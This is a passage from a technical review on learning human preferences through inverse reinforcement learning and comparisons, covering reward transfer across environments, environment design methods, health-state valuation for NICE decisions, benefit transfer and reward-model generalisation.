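But some rewards can't be learned from any number of experts. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. Adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward then doesn't change any choice. An assistant could watch people in a hundred cities decide whether to take an umbrella and still not learn how much they like sunshine for its own sake. This ambiguity is harmless while the assistant only packs umbrellas, but it matters once the assistant books holidays, because the destination affects what weather people get.

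Rolland and colleagues therefore derive a weaker condition for transfer to a particular new environment. Observations from two environments are enough for a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward function any further. They checked this on a 400-state grid with wind whose direction doesn't depend on what the agent does. After they had observed four experts under different wind patterns, observing more added nothing, and the learned reward worked for other wind patterns even though they hadn't fully identified it. They suspect that four experts were enough because of the number of wind directions.

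In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify an unrestricted reward function. The learned rewards still transferred to a third environment with much more volatile productivity. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features made it possible to identify the reward exactly.

### Almost identical environments

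A rank condition either holds or fails, and a tiny error in the transition probabilities can change which. Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety for such errors, but their theorem still assumes exact knowledge of how each expert behaves. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly transfer can fail with only a good estimate of that behavior.

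Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount rate is 0.9, and the experts also value randomness. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. (This β isn't the reliability of a person's answers.)

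Suppose the system learns the opposite of the true reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions do nothing, so the expert picks them at random, which is also optimal for the reversed reward. In the second, the actions matter only a little. With β at 0.1, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 48% of the time, while an expert with the reversed reward would take it about 52% of the time. Under the reversed reward, the expert's behaviour scores only about 0.013 below the best possible.

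The two environments satisfy the rank condition for any positive β. With perfect knowledge of the expert, the difference between 48% and 52% would be enough to reject the reversed reward. But telling these percentages apart reliably takes many hundreds of observations, and a smaller β requires more.

In the new environment, an agent in state 0 can choose to stay there or move to state 1, which it can never leave. An agent with the true reward soon moves to state 1, where the reward is. An agent with the reversed reward stays in state 0 with a probability of about 96% at each step.

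| Starting state | Value with the true reward | Value with the reversed reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.48 | 5.85 | 9.63 |
| 1 | 16.93 | 16.93 | 0 |
| Either, with equal probability | 16.20 | 11.39 | 4.81 |

The values are discounted totals of the true reward plus the bonus for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report the loss of 4.81. The transition rule printed in their paper describes a slightly different environment, in which the agent can leave state 1, and the loss there is about 1.14. Both losses are far larger than the 0.013 in the environment where the system learned.

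Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by comparing the reward changes that can't be detected from an expert's behaviour in each. In an environment with transition probabilities $P$, these are all the changes of the form $v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s')$. They form a subspace, like a line or plane through the origin. With experts in both environments, only the changes that lie in both subspaces remain undetectable. If the subspaces are nearly parallel, a small error in estimating the experts' behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, just as slightly shifting one of two nearly parallel lines moves their crossing point a long way.

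*Principal angles* measure this. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on. The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces include constant changes. The second, $\theta_2$, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, but its size also shows how comfortably it holds. If each expert's behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment with the same states, actions and discount rate is at most

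$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

The constants η and σ depend on the discount rate, the size of the rewards and how random the experts are. In the two-state example, $\theta_2$ is about 4 degrees when β is 0.1, and dividing by the squared sine multiplies the error by about 900. When β is 0.75, the largest value allowed, $\theta_2$ is about 36 degrees and the error is multiplied by about 11.

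The bound is too loose to certify a real system. For the usual kind of randomness, the constants grow exponentially as the discount rate γ approaches 1. With γ at 0.9, two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the product of just two of the factors is about two trillion. The angle is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss.

The experiments support that use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two experts in a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They then tested it with a south wind, and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped directions. Stronger winds made the two training environments more different, and the rewards transferred better. The experiments used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert, far more than a household robot could get from its owner.

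Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, with a single expert, the loss stays small if the largest principal angle between the old and new environments is small enough. This covers slight changes in the dynamics, a case Skalse and Abate left open in 2023, but only for noisy experts and rewards of limited size. The size limit excludes reward functions like the one that had to assign 1,122 to a broken glass.

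### Why these results are compatible

The negative theorems apply when the data come from one environment, the reward may depend on the next state, and behaviour must be exactly optimal. Each positive result changes at least one of these conditions. Amin and colleagues restrict the reward to states. Rolland and colleagues restrict it to states and actions, and add a second environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also restrict it to states and actions but accept a small loss, which lets them give a guarantee using only one environment.

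The tray problem shows what a second environment adds when rewards do depend on the next state. Suppose the robot watches a noisy owner in both houses. From how often the owner walks fast, it can infer that doing so is worth 3 less than walking slowly in the first house and 19 less in the second. Writing $X$ and $Y$ for the rewards of a fast walk with intact and broken glasses, relative to a slow one, the robot gets

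$$0.8X + 0.2Y = -3, \qquad 0.4X + 0.6Y = -19$$

The solution is $X = 5$ and $Y = -35$, which matches the true rewards. Two houses are enough because a fast walk has two possible results. If a walk could also end with the glasses scratched, there would be three unknowns and the robot would need a third house with a different mix of results. The theorem about two experts doesn't have this requirement because it assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the result of an action. A designer should check that assumption before using the theorem to decide how many environments are needed.

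A designer eliciting preferences must often choose between observing the person in more environments and asking about results directly. In the tray problem, a few comparisons between a slow walk, a fast walk and a breakage could replace observing the person in the second house, but only if the designer thought to ask about breakages.

Recent work makes the guarantees less dependent on identifying the whole reward function. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how sensitive the best behaviour in each environment is to each part of the reward. A part that has little effect on behaviour where the expert acts takes many demonstrations to learn, and a part that has no effect there cannot be learned. An error in such a part causes loss only in environments where behaviour depends on it. They use this measure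 to choose where to watch the expert. After $n$ rounds of demonstrations, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/$n$, however many environments there are. In an environment outside that set, some loss can remain no matter how many demonstrations are collected. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the system knows how noisy the expert is. If the expert's behaviour departs from this model, the bound on the loss gains an extra term proportional to the departure.

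Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address a different obstacle. A new environment may lead to states that a given person rarely visited. They pool data from many people who act in the same environment but have different rewards, assuming that these rewards all combine a small number of shared patterns. One person's data can then fill gaps in another's, as long as someone visited each state. In their experiments, the learned rewards led to less regret in new environments than the alternatives they tested. A household assistant using this approach would learn from what other owners did in a room that its own owner never enters, assuming that its owner's tastes combine the same patterns as theirs.

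## In which situations should the questions be set?

The robot with the tray could learn from a second house because walking fast had different results there. Its owner could teach it in new settings without moving house, by demonstrating in a deliberately cluttered room or comparing two walks through a simulated house.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that observing a person in a new situation can reveal preferences that the original situation leaves unclear. In their example, a person in a maze always takes the shortest path to one square, and the path runs through a second square. The person may care only about the first square, or may also like the second one a little. Watching them walk the same maze again wouldn't settle which is true. Their behaviour in a maze with different walls shows that the second square has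 some value to them too. In another maze, they head for the second square when it is at most four steps away and the first is at least 11 steps away, which gives a rough idea of how much they value one relative to the other.

### Finding every reward by binary search

A system that may choose any task can learn the reward of every state with few demonstrations. Amin, Jiang and Singh prove that getting every reward to within ε of the truth takes a number of demonstrations of order log(1/ε). In the construction that Amin and colleagues use, the environment stays the same and only the known task reward R changes:

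1. Pick a reference state and set its reward to zero, since only differences between states matter.
2. In every other state, let the person either stay for good or move to the reference state for good.
3. The person stays in state $s$ if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, so the choice shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s).
4. Set −R(s) to the middle of the range that remains, and repeat.

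Suppose that in the reference state, a robot is waiting in the hallway. Its owner's reward is 0.3 for having it in the kitchen and −0.6 for having it in the bedroom, but the system has only the information that both values lie between −1 and 1. The task reward covers everything else that matters, such as cleaning done or battery used.

| Demonstration | Task reward, kitchen | Owner's choice | Range left for kitchen | Task reward, bedroom | Owner's choice | Range left for bedroom |
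|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stay | 0 to 1 | 0 | Leave | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | Leave | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | Leave | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | Stay | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | Leave | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | Stay | −0.625 to −0.5 |

Each demonstration halves both ranges, so after seven, the midpoint of each range is within 0.01 of the true value. Seven would also be enough for a house with 100 rooms, because the system searches all of them at once. But each demonstration would then include a choice in every room, so the owner would make 700 choices.

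Amin and Singh had earlier proved a similar result without changing the task reward. Their system first finds the person's favourite and least favourite states by having them choose between pairs of states. Then, for each remaining state, it offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the favourite and least favourite, and adjusts the odds until it finds where the person switches. This is the standard gamble again, except that the system observes what the person does instead of asking.

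Nobody eliciting preferences from real people has this much freedom. Amin and colleagues call the ability to choose any task a strong assumption, and Amin and Singh call complete control of the environment unrealistic. A designer can't build a bedroom whose only exit leads to a lifetime in the hallway, or attach a reward of exactly 0.625 in the owner's units. The search also requires the owner to choose perfectly. In the fourth demonstration, the options in the bedroom differ in value by only 0.025. An owner who follows the logistic model with β at 4 would choose the better one only about 52% of the time, and a single wrong choice permanently excludes the true value.

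If the system can change only the task reward in one fixed environment, some preferences may stay hidden. For example, if every route to work crosses the same bridge, offering a commuter bonuses for particular routes won't reveal what they think of bridges. Amin and colleagues show that the guaranteed accuracy depends on how much the available behaviours differ from each other, measured in the direction where they differ least.

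Limited control can still help a lot. Amin and Singh simulated a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The learner could only add walls. In each round it considered ten random mazes and chose the one that would shrink the feasible set most in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, the lowest error they could get was above 5. Most of the improvement therefore came from using many mazes, and choosing them well removed much of the remaining error.

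### Choosing where to watch someone act

Shrinking the feasible set treats every error in the reward as equally important. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead look for the environment where acting on the system's current belief would be worst for the person. For each environment, the system finds the behaviour with the lowest expected regret under its belief. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest expected regret is largest.

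In the tray problem, suppose the robot gives probability 1/2 to each of its two candidate reward functions. In the first house, both favour walking slowly, so the expected regret is zero and a demonstration there is pointless. In the house with uneven floors, walking slowly still has the higher expected reward, but its regret is 11 if the alternative reward function is the true one. The expected regret is therefore 5.5, so the robot should ask its owner to demonstrate there.

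This rule ignores uncertainty about states that no sensible behaviour would visit in any of the environments. If the highest expected regret falls to zero, the average reward function under the belief leads to optimal behaviour in every environment in the set. The designer must list these environments but doesn't need to assign them probabilities, and the guarantee doesn't apply to environments outside the list.

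Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The expert always went to the nearest goal, so demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only that goal. With two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the system found all three goals and most of the lava. Random mazes did worse, partly because some had no route to any goal and so gave the system no information.

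Larger tests used separate sets of environments for demonstrations and for testing. The environments differed either in their walls or in gravity and the shape of a simulated body. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The scores below are for the test environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
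|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged body) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Learning from several environments beat learning from one in nearly every case, but choosing them carefully beat choosing them at random in only two of the four tasks. In the other two, random choice did about as well, given standard errors of 4 to 13 points. Where the situation is easy to vary, a designer may get much of the benefit by choosing at random. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions directly scored 130, better than any learned reward, although copying failed badly in two of the other tasks and did poorly in the maze.

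### Inventing the scene for a comparison

CRED applies environment design to comparisons, which don't require the person to demonstrate anything. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) describe a delivery robot that has to learn how its user weighs distance against different surfaces. Suppose one candidate reward function penalises grass and another doesn't. If the shortest route is paved, it is the best route under both candidates, so the robot has no useful comparison to offer. If the shortest route crossed a lawn, the best route would go around the lawn under the first candidate and across it under the second, and asking the user to compare the two routes would help the robot tell the candidates apart.

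CRED searches for such scenes as follows:

1. It draws many sets of reward weights from its belief and keeps a few that differ most from each other.
2. For each set, it works out the behaviour that would be best if those weights were the true ones.
3. It calculates the information gain from every pair of behaviours and keeps the best pair.
4. It changes the environment's settings and repeats the second and third steps, using the results so far to predict which settings to try next.
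5. It shows the person the best pair it found in any environment.

The 2025 experiments used ten simulated users. In the first, the questions used variations of one 15-by-15 map of brick, gravel, sand and grass, and the researchers tested the learned rewards on three other maps. Behaviour based on CRED's rewards fell short of the best possible reward by an average of 0.70%. The best alternative, which compared randomly generated paths, fell short by 4.43%. In the second experiment, the questions used an invented network of nine junctions, and the test used real streets from OpenStreetMap. CRED fell short by 0.01% and the best alternative by 0.33%. Tung and colleagues report these differences as reductions of 84% and 97%, but the second is only about a third of a percentage point, and only the first was statistically significant against every alternative. CRED also needed about 15 questions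 to converge, while random paths needed about 25.

On the three unseen maps, each part of the method alone did slightly worse than comparing random paths. Generating a path for each candidate without changing the environment left a shortfall of 4.54%, and changing the environment without generating such paths left a shortfall of 4.77%.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to landing a spacecraft in wind, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and planning delivery routes with different surfaces. This time they measured the correlation between true and learned rewards, which was 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively. CRED did better than methods that chose environments at random, except that one of them matched it on delivery routes by comparing random paths that didn't have to reach the destination.

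They then asked 25 people to answer six questions for each method on the table and delivery tasks. For the table, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random paths in random environments, and 0.51 with a method that kept to one environment and its current best guess. The difference between CRED and random paths wasn't statistically significant on this task. For delivery, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. People also found CRED's comparisons easier, rating them 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5 for random paths, and reported less mental effort.

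But the researchers told the participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This let them score the answers against a known reward function. It also meant that the study tested whether people could recognise a given preference in a picture of a route, but not whether their own preferences would be the same in front of a real robot.

CRED chooses unusual scenes, but it is still broad rather than targeted elicitation with better stimuli, because it maximises information about all the reward weights. It might invent a gravel street and ask about it even if the robot's town has no gravel. Tung and colleagues note that their search also works with other objectives. A designer who had a task distribution could use it to find scenes with a high task-weighted information gain or a high value of information. The streets would still be imaginary,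 but the person's answers would bear on deliveries the robot is likely to make.

MacKay's warning about models that can't represent the truth also applies to CRED, which assumes that preferences are a weighted sum of known features. If the user minds grass only after rain and no feature covers wet ground, generating more environments with grass won't help CRED learn this.

### Choices with uncertain results

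A designer can also vary how certain the result of a choice is. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, no one would quarantine the traveller, so the decision reveals nothing about the official's values. When the traveller has symptoms but no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against personal freedom.

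The same is true of the tray. The true reward is 10 for a fast walk with the glasses intact, −30 for a breakage and 5 for a slow walk, so the owner should switch to a slow walk once the chance of a breakage exceeds 12.5%. An owner who valued a breakage at −10 would switch at 25%. The two owners make the same choice when breakage is impossible or certain, and differ only when the risk is between 12.5% and 25%.

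Laidlaw and Russell study yes/no decisions such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and $1-c$ the cost of missing one. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treating has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$ and not treating has an expected cost of $q(1-c)$. The doctor should treat when $q \ge c$. An observer who knows $q$ for each patient can therefore learn $c$ from where the decisions change. To estimate it to within ε with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

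$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ is roughly the density of patients whose probability is close to $c$. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a fifth as common, the number rises to 369. If every diagnosis is certain, no number of decisions is enough.

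A system that could choose the cases would need only four, since this is another binary search. That calculation and the theorem both assume that the doctor applies the threshold without random errors, which is hardest to believe for borderline patients. Laidlaw and Russell allow for some systematic errors. If the doctor ignores part of the evidence and the observer knows which part, $c$ can be learned from about as many decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know which part, learning $c$ takes more decisions and further assumptions. Both results assume that people minimise expected cost, which they often don't.

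### Do people judge imagined situations as they judge real ones?

All of these methods depend on the answer carrying over from the situation in the question to the one where the system acts. Laidlaw and Russell prefer observing real decisions to asking about abstract ones, because people may choose differently when they read a description of a risk than when they learn about it from experience.

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built a system that invents behaviour and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The designer can set how realistic the invented behaviour should be. In one test, the agent trained far from a trap but later had to start near it. The system learned to avoid the trap, whereas systems that asked only about behaviour in the training environment never learned about it and never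 completed the later task.

The best degree of realism depended on the task. Unrealistic queries were essential in the trap test, which the researchers had designed to require them. In a car-racing game, where training and testing were alike, queries limited to physically possible behaviour worked best. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may struggle to interpret unrealistic scenes, but their users were simulated and labelled every scene by the true reward. The experiments therefore leave out the human errors that would make unrealistic queries risky.

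The closest studies of people are about surveys and shopping, and they disagree. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey judgments of immigrants with real behaviour. When respondents compared two immigrants side by side, the estimated effects of the immigrants' characteristics were within 2 percentage points of the real ones on average. In *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* (Aoki and Akai, 2022), people in a laboratory chose between oranges with different prices and carbon footprints. They were willing to pay 0.53 yen per gram of carbon saved when the purchase was real and 0.52 yen when it was hypothetical.

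Other studies found clear differences. In three laboratory and field experiments reported in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, people valued goods differently when they didn't have to buy them. In the laboratory experiment, people making hypothetical choices were less likely to say they had considered whether they needed the item. Forster and Neugebauer, in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, call the research limited and inconclusive, but several of the studies they list found that surveys got the relative effects of different factors about right, even when they got the overall level of behaviour wrong.

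If that pattern holds for household robots, comparisons are a sensible format, because anything that raises the value of both options equally cancels out. They don't help when an imagined scene makes one drawback seem smaller than it is. Suppose a user's true penalty is 1 for each minute of delay and 3 for crossing asphalt, but a minute seems only half as bad when the user is looking at a map and isn't hungry. The robot would learn the right ranking of surfaces but take detours of up to six minutes to avoid asphalt, when the user would accept only three. Each five-minute detour would leave the user 2 units worse off than crossing the asphalt, and more questions about maps would only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong estimate.

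One remedy is to give some of the answers real consequences. *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world* describes shopping experiments in which researchers carry out one of the participant's purchases, chosen at random. People are willing to pay less under this rule than when every choice is hypothetical. A delivery robot could likewise tell its user that it will take one of the chosen routes when it delivers tonight's dinner. This works for real streets, but not for the invented streets that CRED may find most informative, or for accidents that no one wants to stage. High stakes may also make hypothetical answers less reliable. According to *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, the theory of planned behaviour implies that people's stated intentions match their actions less closely when the personal risk is high.

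## How well have preferences elicited from people served later decisions?

Most robotics experiments on preference learning simulate the person, so they mainly show what happens when people answer the way the model assumes. Health and environmental economists have for decades collected answers from real people and reused them in decisions that nobody had specified when the interviews took place. Developers of language models now do much the same with people's comparisons of responses.

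### Valuing 3,125 health states by asking about 102

The EQ-5D-5L is a health questionnaire on which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at one of five levels from no problems to extreme problems. That gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A *value set* assigns each state a utility. Full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states people consider worse than being dead are negative.

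The EQ-5D-5L describes 3,125 health states, too many for one person to value in an interview. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) interviewed 1,200 people about 102 of these states. Each person valued ten of them by *time trade-off*. If someone considers ten years in a state as good as six years in full health, the state is worth 6/10 = 0.6. A variant for states worse than death adds ten healthy years at the start and allows values down to −1.

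A statistical model fills in the other states. In its basic form, it starts at 1 and subtracts an amount $d$ for each of the five dimensions, depending on the level $\ell_i$ that the person reports for dimension $i$:

$$\text{value} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{5} d_{i,\ell_i}$$

Having no problems subtracts nothing from the score, which leaves 5 × 4 = 20 amounts to estimate. If slight mobility problems lower the score by 0.05 and severe pain lowers it by 0.30, a person with only those two problems scores 1 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.65, even if no respondent valued that combination. The model assumes that severe pain lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the person is also depressed. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues argue in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (2023) that estimating every such interaction would require an unmanageable number of health states,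 and that there is no evidence that it is needed.

Of the 102 states, 86 came from an international protocol. These were the worst possible state, five very mild ones, and 80 that researchers picked by simulating how well different sets would recover the model's parameters. The other 16 came from a larger Indian study and were the ones that most improved predictions when added to the 86.

The designers chose this broad elicitation deliberately. Critics of an earlier value set for England had complained that its health states weren't typical of those in cost-effectiveness studies. Rowen and colleagues replied that choosing states because they are common doesn't improve the estimates even for common states, which is surprising if one expects asking about particular states to improve the estimates for them.

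### Did it help to ask about common states?

Yang describes the evidence in a doctoral thesis. In 1996, 126 students had rated all 243 states of the EQ-5D-3L, an older version with three levels per dimension. This let Yang's team fit the additive model to the ratings of only some states and compare its predictions with the real averages. They called a state common if it appeared at all in data on 5,269 people, and rare if it didn't. The errors below are root mean squared errors, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and full health is 1.

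| How the researchers chose the states | States rated | Error for common states | Error for rare states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UK study | 42 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| Proposal based on patient data | 47 | 0.064 | 0.099 |
| Random, common states only | 18 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| Random, all states | 18 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Balanced | 18 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Random, common states only | 54 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
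| Random, all states | 54 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Balanced | 54 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

In a balanced (*orthogonal*) design, every pairing of levels on any two dimensions appears equally often. Restricting a random sample to common states barely changed the error for common states and increased it by about half for rare ones. The proposal in the second row comes from *Improving valuation sampling of EQ-5D health states*, which argues for using survey or registry data to choose the states. All but two of its 47 states were common, but its predictions for common states were less accurate than those from a balanced set of 18.

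The likely reason is that all the states share the same few parameters, so a question about a rare state also improves the prediction for a common one. Patients' problems also tend to occur together, and if people who can't walk far are usually also in pain, one can't tell from their health states which problem makes those states worse. These results fit Bickford Smith and colleagues' observation that learning the parameters of a linear model usually improves its predictions everywhere.

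The test is slightly biased against targeting, though, because it gave a state that occurred in one patient the same weight as one that occurred in hundreds. A real task distribution would give the more common state far more weight.

A larger test of the five-level version gave targeting more support. In *Effect of Health State Sampling Methods on Model Predictions of EQ-5D-5L Values*, by Yang, Luo and colleagues, 1,603 students each rated about 197 of the 3,125 states, together covering them all. On a scale from 0 to 100, predictions for the whole set had an error of 3.44 points when based on the 86 states of the international protocol, and 3.40 when based on a balanced set of only 25. Some of that error is noise in the students' averages, which typically had standard errors of 1.5 points or slightly more. Predictions from the 86 states were off by more than 5 points for about 440 states,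 compared with about 150 for the balanced set.

But the small set did badly on mild states. For someone with slight mobility problems and slight anxiety, the students' average was 73.7, while the prediction was 67.2 from the 25-state set and 71.7 from the 86-state set. Removing the worst state and the five mildest from the international protocol cut its overall error to 3.00 but worsened its predictions for mild states.

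So targeting did help here, probably because the additive model fits less well near full health. If the model is right, a designer can ask whichever questions best estimate its parameters, but if it is wrong in a region where most of the later decisions fall, some of the questions should cover that region.

This evidence comes entirely from ratings by students, and the later UK interviews used a different method with a representative sample. It is still unusually direct, because it includes answers to the questions that the system would have skipped.

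### Thirty-year-old answers in new decisions

Health services use value sets to decide what to pay for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares treatments by their cost per *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by its utility. Suppose a £100,000 treatment raises a patient's utility from 0.3 to 0.7 for ten years. Ignoring discounting, the patient gains 4 QALYs, at a cost of £25,000 per QALY. NICE now uses thresholds of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so this treatment would look cost-effective.

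Until 2026, the utilities in these calculations came from interviews with the British public in 1993. The respondents did not know which treatments their answers would help to judge. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) used the new value set to recalculate 39 NICE decisions published between 2016 and 2024. They converted the old utilities using data from 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire.

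| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% |
| Other, improves quality of life only | 11 | −37.5% |
| Other, also extends life | 11 | Up in 7, down in 4 |

Nearly all the utilities went up, and low ones rose the most. In the example above, 0.3 might become 0.5 while 0.7 became only 0.75. The treatment would then gain 2.5 QALYs instead of 4, so each QALY would cost £40,000, which is over the threshold. But a drug that gave the same patient two extra years at the lower level of health would gain 1 QALY instead of 0.6. NICE acknowledges that the change could disadvantage people with some chronic and disabling conditions.

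Nobody has separated how much of these differences comes from changes in people's preferences and how much from changes in method. NICE argues that answers from the early 1990s are unlikely to reflect what people value now, and anxiety, depression and usual activities do have more weight in the new value set. But the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model all changed too. For example, the old model subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem, which affected 211 of the 243 states.

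The recalculation shows that the two value sets differ enough to matter for real treatments, and that an error in a value set would push many decisions in the same direction. It doesn't measure regret either, because finding out which set would have led to better decisions requires the public's true utilities.

Replacing old answers was also slow. NICE declined to use the value set for England that researchers published in 2018, after independent reviewers questioned the quality of the data and the modelling. NICE confirmed only on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new UK set (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). A household assistant could repeat its questions far more easily, but it would need a reason to suspect that the old answers no longer held.

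### Moving a value from one place to another

Governments often want to know what people would pay for cleaner water or a new nature reserve but have no time to survey them. They can instead use *benefit transfer*, which applies an estimate from a study done elsewhere. The simplest version, value transfer, uses the original figure unchanged. Function transfer takes the equation researchers fitted at the original site and applies it to the characteristics of the new one. For example, if households near one lake would pay £30 each for cleaner water, and the equation shows that willingness to pay rises with income, function transfer would predict less than £30 for a poorer but otherwise similar area.

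To test a transfer, researchers also run a survey at the new site and compare the results. *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?* collected 1,071 such comparisons from 31 studies. The median error was 39%. The mean was 172%, but it falls to 42% without a few outliers. The largest error was 7,496%, meaning the borrowed value was about 76 times the local one.

Function transfers had smaller errors than value transfers, and combining data from several studies tended to reduce errors. Geographic similarity between the two sites was important for value transfers. Transfers were more accurate for changes in the quantity of something than for changes in its quality. They were also more accurate when the estimates came from contingent valuation, which asks people directly what they would pay, than when they came from other methods.

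The advantage of function transfer is what the theorems on transfer predict. A single number mixes people's preferences with the circumstances in which they expressed them, while an equation is meant to separate the two. It can do so only for characteristics that someone measured. If an equation includes income but not whether people swim in the lake, for example, its estimate for a new site will still reflect swimming habits at the first site.

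How much a 39% error matters depends on the decision. Suppose households near the new lake would pay £20 each, and the borrowed estimate is 39% too high, at £27.80. If the clean-up costs £25 per household, the council goes ahead and each household loses a net £5. If it costs £10 or £40, the council makes the right choice despite the error. Estimates with a median error of this size are probably good enough for ruling out projects that are nowhere near worthwhile, but a poor basis for deciding close cases.

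These errors measure the difference between the borrowed values and a local survey's estimates, which are themselves inexact. Some of the difference is sampling noise in the local survey, so the borrowed values may be more accurate than they look. But if people overstate what they would pay in both surveys, the transfer will look more accurate than it is.

### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

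A *reward model* scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on comparisons between responses, usually made by people, and then use its scores to train or steer other models on prompts those people never saw. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines the usual measure of success as the share of comparisons not used in training where the reward model scores the preferred response higher, with half credit for ties. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

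Comparisons held out from training can still closely resemble the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models across a real change of domain. It trains each model on preferences from a single domain, then tests it on held-out comparisons from that domain and on all the other domains in the same category. Each domain has its own prompts, response styles and rules for annotators, and no stage of training includes examples from the other domains. The training labels come from a weaker model, which stands in for human supervision that covers only part of what the system will do.

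*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an earlier experiment on smaller changes. The reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of prompts and responses. Translating the prompts into other languages reduced this to 70.29%, and replacing some words in the responses with random ones reduced it to 65.69%. Guessing would give 50%, so the second change removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance. The people's preferences hadn't changed in either case, so the losses came from the reward model's failure to recognise the same preferences in an unfamiliar form.

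When reward models are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, both the subjects and the judgments can differ. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on several public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general-purpose prompts. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the best accuracy. Of the other datasets, SHP did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many comparisons about safety. The paper attributes this to coverage, meaning that SHP's comparisons were better connected to those in the test. The two safety-related datasets also produced reasonably large differences in score between good and bad responses, so a reward model can separate responses clearly on its own subject and still be of little use on another. Because UltraFeedback's judgments come largely from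 a language model, this result is stronger evidence about coverage than about reusing human preferences.

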